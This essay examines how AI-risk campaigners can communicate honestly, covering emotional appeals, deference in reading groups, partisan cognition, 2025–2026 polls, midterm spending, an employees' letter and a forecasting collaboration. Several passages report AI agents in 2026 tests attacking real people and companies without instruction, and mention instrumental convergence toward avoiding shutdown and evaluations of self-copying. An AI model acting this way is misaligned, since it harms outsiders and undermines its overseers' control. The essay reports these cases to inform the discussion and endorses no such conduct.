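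The best case for this position starts with the other side's conduct. Companies advertise the benefits of their products, and Trippenbach and colleagues describe new political funds set up to help elect American legislators who are inclined not to regulate AI. If the people warning of danger qualify every sentence and their opponents don't, the public may hear only the opponents and get a less accurate picture than if both sides had simplified. Every message also leaves something out. And if there is a real chance that everyone will die, the harm from an exaggerated headline seems small compared with the benefit of reducing that chance.

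People who object to misleading campaigns complain that an audience learns little from stories chosen only for their effect. They can hold this view without objecting to emotion. Anyone can also argue that high stakes justify misleading the public. Someone who believes that AI will soon cure cancer could use this argument to justify hiding the risks, since more people would die with every delay. Each side would then feel entitled to mislead the public because it was sure of being right, and the public would lose its best means of finding out which side was right.

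Misleading campaigns can also fail to achieve their own goals. In the vaccine experiments, speakers who had expressed unjustified certainty lost more trust once the facts came out. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that opponents could portray a campaign about everyday harms as a moral panic. Exaggeration would make that easier. It can also lead to the wrong law. A public that fears robot armies might demand a ban on humanoid robots, which would do nothing about a dangerous system running in a data centre.

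None of the experiments compared an accurate emotional message with a misleading one, so they can't show how much a campaign loses by being honest. But they weaken the claim that a campaign has to choose between honesty and success. Johanna's more credible, hopeful article did at least as well on regulation as the frightening one, and Engagious' focus groups reacted strongly to a real event. Until someone shows that misleading messages achieve much more than accurate ones, campaigners have little basis for accepting the damage those messages do.

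### When emotion fits the evidence

Strong feelings about an unlikely event, including fear, are reasonable if the event would be terrible. A person who learns that her house has a 5% chance of burning down tonight should be frightened, even though it will probably be fine. Such feelings become misleading when they depend on a false belief about how likely the event is or what it would involve.

A campaigner can test whether the emotion she stirs fits the evidence by imagining that, straight after her talk, a critic hands every listener a page of facts she left out. The page covers how common the harm is, the conditions under which it happened, and the best objection to her conclusion. The emotion fits the evidence if most listeners would still think she had given them a fair picture, but if they would feel tricked, it depended on what she left out.

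The story of the UK government's 2026 test, in which AI agents acted against real people without being told to, should pass. The critic's page would add the number of runs, the missing safeguards and the lack of real-world harm. Those facts might calm listeners a little, but most of what alarmed them would still be true. The same story illustrated with a red-eyed robot would probably fail, because listeners would learn they had feared the wrong thing.

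She can also actually run the test, with a small audience and a page written by a critic. She should ask listeners whether they wish they had known the facts earlier, and what they now think the probability is. Asking only whether they are still afraid isn't enough, because fear can outlast the belief that caused it, as it does in people who fear spiders they know are harmless. If their estimates before they read the page were much higher than her own, the talk had frightened them into believing the risk was greater than she thinks it is.

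Hopeful messages need the same test. An article about promising safety research may leave readers feeling that experts have the problem under control. If they then read on the critic's page that nobody yet knows how to make the research work on more capable systems, and feel that the article falsely reassured them, it was as misleading as one that exaggerated the danger.

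## Group loyalty inside and outside the movement

Both campaigners who warn about AI and the audiences they hope to inform often judge a claim partly by who makes it and whose side it helps. A critic's page of facts can therefore correct a talk's errors only if listeners are willing to believe the critic.

### How weak arguments survive in a reading group

Many people come to AI safety through university clubs, introductory courses and reading groups. In 2023 Michael Chen argued that such groups can convince people of conclusions they don't understand. Organisers want to bring people into the field, so they have a reason to care more about whether an argument persuades newcomers than whether it is sound. Many organisers aren't experts in machine learning, and some may never have faced a strong case against their own view.

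An organiser might quote the share of researchers who see a given chance of catastrophe, but leave out how widely researchers disagree. She might also call instrumental convergence inevitable, although it is a hypothesis that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Chen also cites Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who works on existential risk himself and thinks that few people can argue for such work without making an obvious mistake.

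Members of a reading group may skim the text and then defer to it, or to whoever leads the discussion. Chen thinks some notice that they are confused and accept the conclusion anyway. Members can also tell which answer the course favours, so it is awkward to object.

Deference makes agreement look like better evidence than it is. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of five members has a 70% chance of judging it correctly. If they judge it separately and all accept it, there is a 99% chance that it's true. If the leader accepts it and the other four copy her, the chance is only 70%. Deferring to someone who knows more is often sensible, since nobody can check everything, but it misleads people when they count the copied opinions as separate ones.

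Selection does similar damage. Suppose 30 people take a course that relies on a flawed argument. Ten of them spot the flaw, and eight of those ten lose interest and leave. If everyone else stays, only two of the remaining 22 know about the flaw, which is 9%, down from 33%. Next year's discussion leaders will come from those 22.

People may also keep quiet about an ally's bad argument because opponents could exploit the criticism. In a 2023 discussion of AI and public opinion, one participant recalled following Steve McIntyre, a blogger who criticised the statistics in research on past climates. Some people in that field seemed to fear that right-wing media would use any admitted mistake against them. The participant thought this fear was justified, but still wanted them to be honest. This is one person's recollection of another field, and people in AI safety do criticise one another. Leahy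 and Alfour accused their colleagues of lying, and titotal criticised the model behind *AI 2027* in detail. But people who already care about AI risk are much more likely to see those disputes than a newcomer in the first week of a course.

### Chen's remedies

Chen suggests that groups read the text during the meeting, so nobody has to pretend to have read it. The leader can open by asking someone to summarise the argument, then ask members for the strongest case for or against it. He wants leaders to invite disagreement, but not to let every bad idea go unanswered. He also advises them not to start conversations in order to persuade people. They could instead help already motivated people to apply for opportunities in the field. Organisers could also meet machine-learning researchers, for example at their conferences, and would then hear objections that their own members no longer raise.

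He also recommends newer arguments that are "grounded" in real systems. A commenter doubted that these are always more rigorous, and pointed out that a paper with a memorable example from a video game isn't necessarily better reasoned than a long philosophical book. Thomas Kwa advised organisers to work through each argument themselves and use only correct ones. Sometimes this only requires writing out every step and asking someone who knows machine learning whether current systems have the property the argument assumes.

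Chen also gives arguments against his own proposals. People may do useful work without forming their own view of why AI is dangerous. Someone who examines every argument could end up confused and do nothing, and organisers might achieve more by spending their time in other ways. Safety researchers also disagree so much that an organiser can easily mistake a different starting assumption for bad reasoning.

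Another commenter thought Chen had demanded too much balance. He argued that if 10% of researchers think extinction is possible, the views of the other 90% are no reason to dismiss them, because even a 1% risk would be worth reducing. That may justify acting on a minority's warning, but it doesn't justify leaving out what the other 90% think.

Chen's account comes from observation. He didn't count how many groups have these problems or report any trial of his remedies. A trial would be fairly easy to run. Organisers could randomly assign reading groups to the usual format or to Chen's, then compare how well members can state the best objection to the week's argument. They should also question people who drop out, because the dropouts may be the ones who spotted the flaws.

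### Protecting an identity and copying a leader

Outside the movement, researchers have mostly studied loyalty to political parties. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, describes one possible effect, identity-protective cognition, in which people accept or reject evidence to stay in good standing with their group. This can make sense for an individual, because one voter's mistaken belief about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but she could lose friends over an unpopular belief.

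In Kahan's best-known experiment, about 1,100 Americans read a small table of results. For some, it showed whether a skin cream helped a rash, and for others, whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. In the skin-cream table, 223 of the patients who used the cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 of those who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. The cream did harm, because 75% of users improved compared with 84% of non-users, even though more users improved in total. People who were good with numbers usually read this table correctly. On handguns, they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were also the most divided. Later studies haven't consistently found that numeracy makes people more partisan.

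Political scientist Alexander Coppock has collected contrary evidence. In a large set of survey experiments, Democrats and Republicans who read the same argument or facts usually changed their views in the same direction and by similar amounts. Suppose an article raises support for AI testing from 60% to 65% among Democrats and from 40% to 45% among Republicans. The parties are still 20 points apart, so a journalist might conclude that evidence doesn't persuade partisans, even though the article raised support equally in both parties.

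Evidence can weaken belief even in conspiracy theories, which people often consider immune to it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier research in which a conversation with a chatbot, tailored to each person's reasons, substantially and lastingly reduced such beliefs. One possible explanation was that a chatbot belongs to no party or social group, but the paper's new experiment found that the dialogues also reduced belief when people thought they were talking to a human.

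Kahan and Coppock may both be partly right, because someone can find excuses to discount an unwelcome study and still move a little towards its conclusion. For a speaker on AI risk, Coppock's results are more encouraging, because they suggest that a sound argument is worth making to a hostile audience.

A party cue works differently from both because it need not involve any evidence about the issue. It signals where a party or trusted leader stands, and people use it as a shortcut. In a 2003 study by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, students supported a generous or a strict welfare policy depending on which party they thought had endorsed it. A busy voter can reasonably copy a leader she trusts, but her opinion will be only as reliable as his.

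Researchers could tell these effects apart in a debate about AI by giving some Republicans a report on the OpenAI agents' attack, others a statement from a Republican leader, and others both. If the report alone moved them towards concern, that would support Coppock. If it moved them only when the leader agreed with it, the leader's cue would matter more than the evidence.

### Camps and labels

People who argue about AI in public often sort one another into three camps. AI ethics researchers, such as those at the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, focus on harm that AI already causes, including bias and surveillance. AI safety researchers focus on loss of control and other catastrophes. Accelerationists want faster development because they expect great benefits and think delay also harms people. Many people fit none of these camps or more than one. The ethics and safety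 camps both tend to favour regulation, but they have often treated each other as rivals for attention. However, Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

"Doomer" is a label for people who expect AI to end in disaster. Accelerationists can apply it equally to Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence, and to Hubinger, who put the chance at over 10% within a decade. The label suggests a gloomy temperament, so listeners may attribute the belief to temperament without considering the reasons for it. Labels for the other side work the same way. After losing his race for Congress, the New York lawmaker Alex Bores blamed AI "oligarchs", according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The word may fairly describe the donors' power, but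 it doesn't show that their claims about AI are wrong.

*Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, offers a more useful way to sort the arguments of "doomers" and "boomers", the optimists. It divides them into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Two people arguing about a pause might disagree about any of these:

- what counts as superintelligence (definitional)
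- what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 (factual)
- whether more capable agents would be harder to control (causal)
- how much risk one generation may impose on the next (moral)

New evidence could settle the factual question and might help with the causal one, but it can't settle the moral one. Readers can't tell from a label which of the four questions people are arguing about.

### How partisan AI risk has become

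In 2023 a writer feared that AI risk would divide people as climate change had, but took some comfort because he thought people's beliefs about AI weren't strong yet and didn't follow existing tribal lines. Politicians were already more divided than that suggests. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed officials in 2022 and 2023 and found that Republicans were significantly less supportive of government regulation of AI, including rules to make deployed systems safe, robust and fair.

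In April 2025, Democrats and Republicans among the public still held similar views on AI. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that majorities of both thought AI would threaten humanity's future and wanted strict regulation. Democrats were 12 points more supportive of regulation. Party had no significant effect on support after adjusting for ideology, age and other traits, but party and ideology overlap so much that this adjustment can hide a real gap. That summer the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a provision that would have penalised states for regulating AI. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the provision.

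Party conflict was easier to see by December. In a poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, reported in Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, 56% of Democrats wanted their leaders in Congress to block Republican efforts to stop states regulating AI. But only 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to give safety enough priority. That month, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that eight in ten voters preferred careful to rapid development, with Democrats somewhat more in favor of caution.

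Three polls from autumn 2026 show how far apart the parties were after the July attacks and the company heads' call for a slowdown. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a September survey for Politico that grouped people by their 2024 vote. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from the same month.

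| Date | Opinion | Democrats or left | Republicans or right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI will threaten humanity's future | 60% | 53% | 7 points |
| April 2025 | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | 12 points |
| September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% | 11 points |
| September 2026 | AI development should pause | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
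| October 2026 | AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 points |

Democrats were the more worried group on every question in the table, and the gap was widest on the speed of development, which politicians were arguing about. The increase from 7 points to 25 may not mean that the gap grew over time, because the questions differ. Someone can believe that AI threatens humanity without calling the risk of extinction high. Pollsters would have to repeat the same question to measure any change.

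The parties' voters still have a lot in common. Most people in both parties told AP-NORC that the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. In the ABC poll, majorities in both parties saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers. In an audience of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans who matched that poll, 40 Democrats and 24 Republicans would see a high risk of extinction, so a speaker would be wrong to assume that a worried listener must be a Democrat.

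President Trump has given Republicans a strong cue by calling warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposing a slowdown, which he fears would give China an advantage. Senator Bernie Sanders gave people on the left a cue in September 2026 by proposing a ban on developing superintelligence. The partisan gaps fit the idea that voters copy their leaders but don't prove it, because Democrats already tended to favour more regulation. Trump's influence also has limits, since about half of Republicans still say AI is developing too fast, and 67% of all adults disapprove of his handling of AI.

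### Money and accusations in the midterms

Political spending has given voters more reason to see AI as a contest between sides, though the two largest groups that spend on AI each help candidates from both parties. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. Its donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Scripps News reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's political committee raised.

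*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the leaders of Leading the Future warned lawmakers not to be distracted by "demagoguery". It also argues that the side calling for tougher rules has its own transparency problem. A speaker who shares Public First's aims should expect listeners to ask who pays her, and should tell them before they ask.

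Both groups claimed success in the November 2026 midterms. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, ten of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First won (59%), as did 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future (85%), with two of those races still undecided. These rates are weak evidence of either group's influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. The larger spender lost in Bores's primary, where Public First spent $15 million for him and its rival spent $8 million against him.

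The election probably linked criticism of AI companies more closely with Democrats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who won after campaigning against data centres and the AI industry, while several of the largest technology donors gave mainly to Republicans. The Democrats won for many reasons, and HR NEWS notes that voters still didn't rank AI among the issues that decided their votes. But Republicans may now hear a warning about AI risk as part of an opponent's campaign.

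### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that two non-profits supported the initiative and that OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably.

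In the letter, the employees asked for the means to slow down AI development, not for a slowdown now. The next day, however, ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) opened by saying that the employees had urged the government "to slow the pace" of development. Some signatories did want that, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote in a personal comment beside the letter that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". But the article attributed this demand to all of them.

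The blogger thezvi, who endorsed the letter, considers this distinction deliberate in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. People could sign even if they thought it wasn't yet time to slow down, and they didn't have to accept any particular view of the danger. He complained that opponents began by ignoring the distinction. He also wrote that the letter doesn't spell out the full scale of the threat and that he would have gone further. Anyone who accepts Leahy and Alfour's case against withholding could object to the letter for that omission. The personal comments partly answer that objection, because each signatory could add what the joint text left out.

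To readers who judge a letter by who signed it, this one showed agreement across rival companies more than across political parties. A reader who distrusts Anthropic could see that people at Google and Meta had signed too, but those signatures would be less persuasive to someone who distrusts the whole industry.

### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

If disagreement about AI risk came mostly from labels and hasty exchanges, careful people with enough time should be able to reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree investigate the dispute together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, summarises the outcome.

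The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. Over eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

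*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defines such a catastrophe strictly, as extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
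|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's median estimate began 250 times as high as the sceptical group's and ended about 170 times as high. Not all of this small convergence came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

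Both groups could summarise each other's arguments, so ignorance of the other side's case doesn't explain the gap well. They also mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed people's cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

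The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how useful a crux could be with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%. She sees a 20% chance that a certain question resolves "yes" by 2030. A "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. Her estimates are coherent because these two figures, weighted by their chances, average 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7).

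One of the best cruxes for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of the disagreement would remain in 2030 whatever METR found.

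The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Theoretical arguments with many steps rarely moved the sceptics, who said real demonstrations would. The agents' attacks of July 2026 are closer to what the sceptics asked for than anything available in 2023. The attacks don't settle the METR question. Asking the same 22 people again would be informative.

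Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could reflect group loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new information. They haven't tested which explanation is right, and people who defer to their peers may not know which reason is theirs.

Readers disagreed about what the result means. One thought that if an argument can't move clever people with good forecasting records even to 1% or 2%, it is probably not good enough. He added that people who believe they are saving the world have more to lose by changing their minds. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to give a longer argument than someone who expects things to continue as before. The superforecasters' records deserve some weight, though they come from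 short-term questions.

The lack of convergence isn't unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Many felt they understood the problem better afterwards. The forecasters also learned that they agreed more about the distant future. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes, including extinction and a collapse in human well-being.

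Some sceptics disliked their label. One put scare quotes around "risk-concerned" because he counted himself as concerned too. Another wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A newspaper that called these people AI sceptics would correctly report their position in the study, but many readers would assume the sceptics weren't worried.

### Reaching people on the other side

The sceptic who worries about 1% might well support the same safety law as a campaigner who believes 25%. A speaker who makes her own probability a condition of joining the campaign would lose him for no good reason. She can avoid this by keeping what happened, what she expects and what she wants done in separate sentences:

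"In July 2026, AI agents attacked real companies during a test. I think more capable agents could do far more harm, though some experts disagree. I want outside inspectors to test the most powerful systems before release. You may want that too, even if you think I'm wrong about the danger."

A listener who opposes regulation can accept the first sentence without feeling committed to the last. Separating them also makes it harder for a reporter to present a claim about danger as a demand for a pause, though the treatment of the employees' letter suggests that some still will.

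It also helps if the warning comes from more than one kind of person. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), chatbots were less persuasive about people's misconceptions when people saw the chatbots as politically biased. Human speakers who seem partisan may well have the same problem. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that conversations reduced polarisation when Democrats and Republicans met unexpected disagreement from their own side or agreement from the other. A Republican governor who worries about AI, or a Democrat who opposes a pause, could have a similar effect on an audience that expects the reverse.

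Climate Outreach, a British charity, sorts the public into seven groups by their values, finds out whom each group trusts, and trains those people to speak about climate change. A communications worker from the climate field has proposed the same approach for AI, with doctors, scientists and religious leaders as messengers. He expects only modest effects and asks people who know AI safety better to correct him.

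A trusted messenger can also mislead people more easily than a stranger can, because they may adopt her view without looking at the evidence. If campaigners choose a pastor only because her congregation will believe her, they are relying on that trust instead of an argument. She should understand the case well enough to answer questions, say where she learned it, and be free to disagree with the people who invited her.

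Speakers can also concede in public the points on which their opponents are right. One who favours regulation might say:

"Anthropic could gain from the rules it's asking for, and the attack in July did little economic damage. I still think the attack is a serious warning, because nobody told the agents to go after outsiders."

An opponent could quote only the first sentence. The climate researchers worried about this risk, and it is real. But critics will probably raise both points anyway, and listeners who hear them first from a critic have reason to wonder what else the speaker left out. Her allies may also object, and how they treat her afterwards will show newcomers whether the movement tolerates that kind of honesty.
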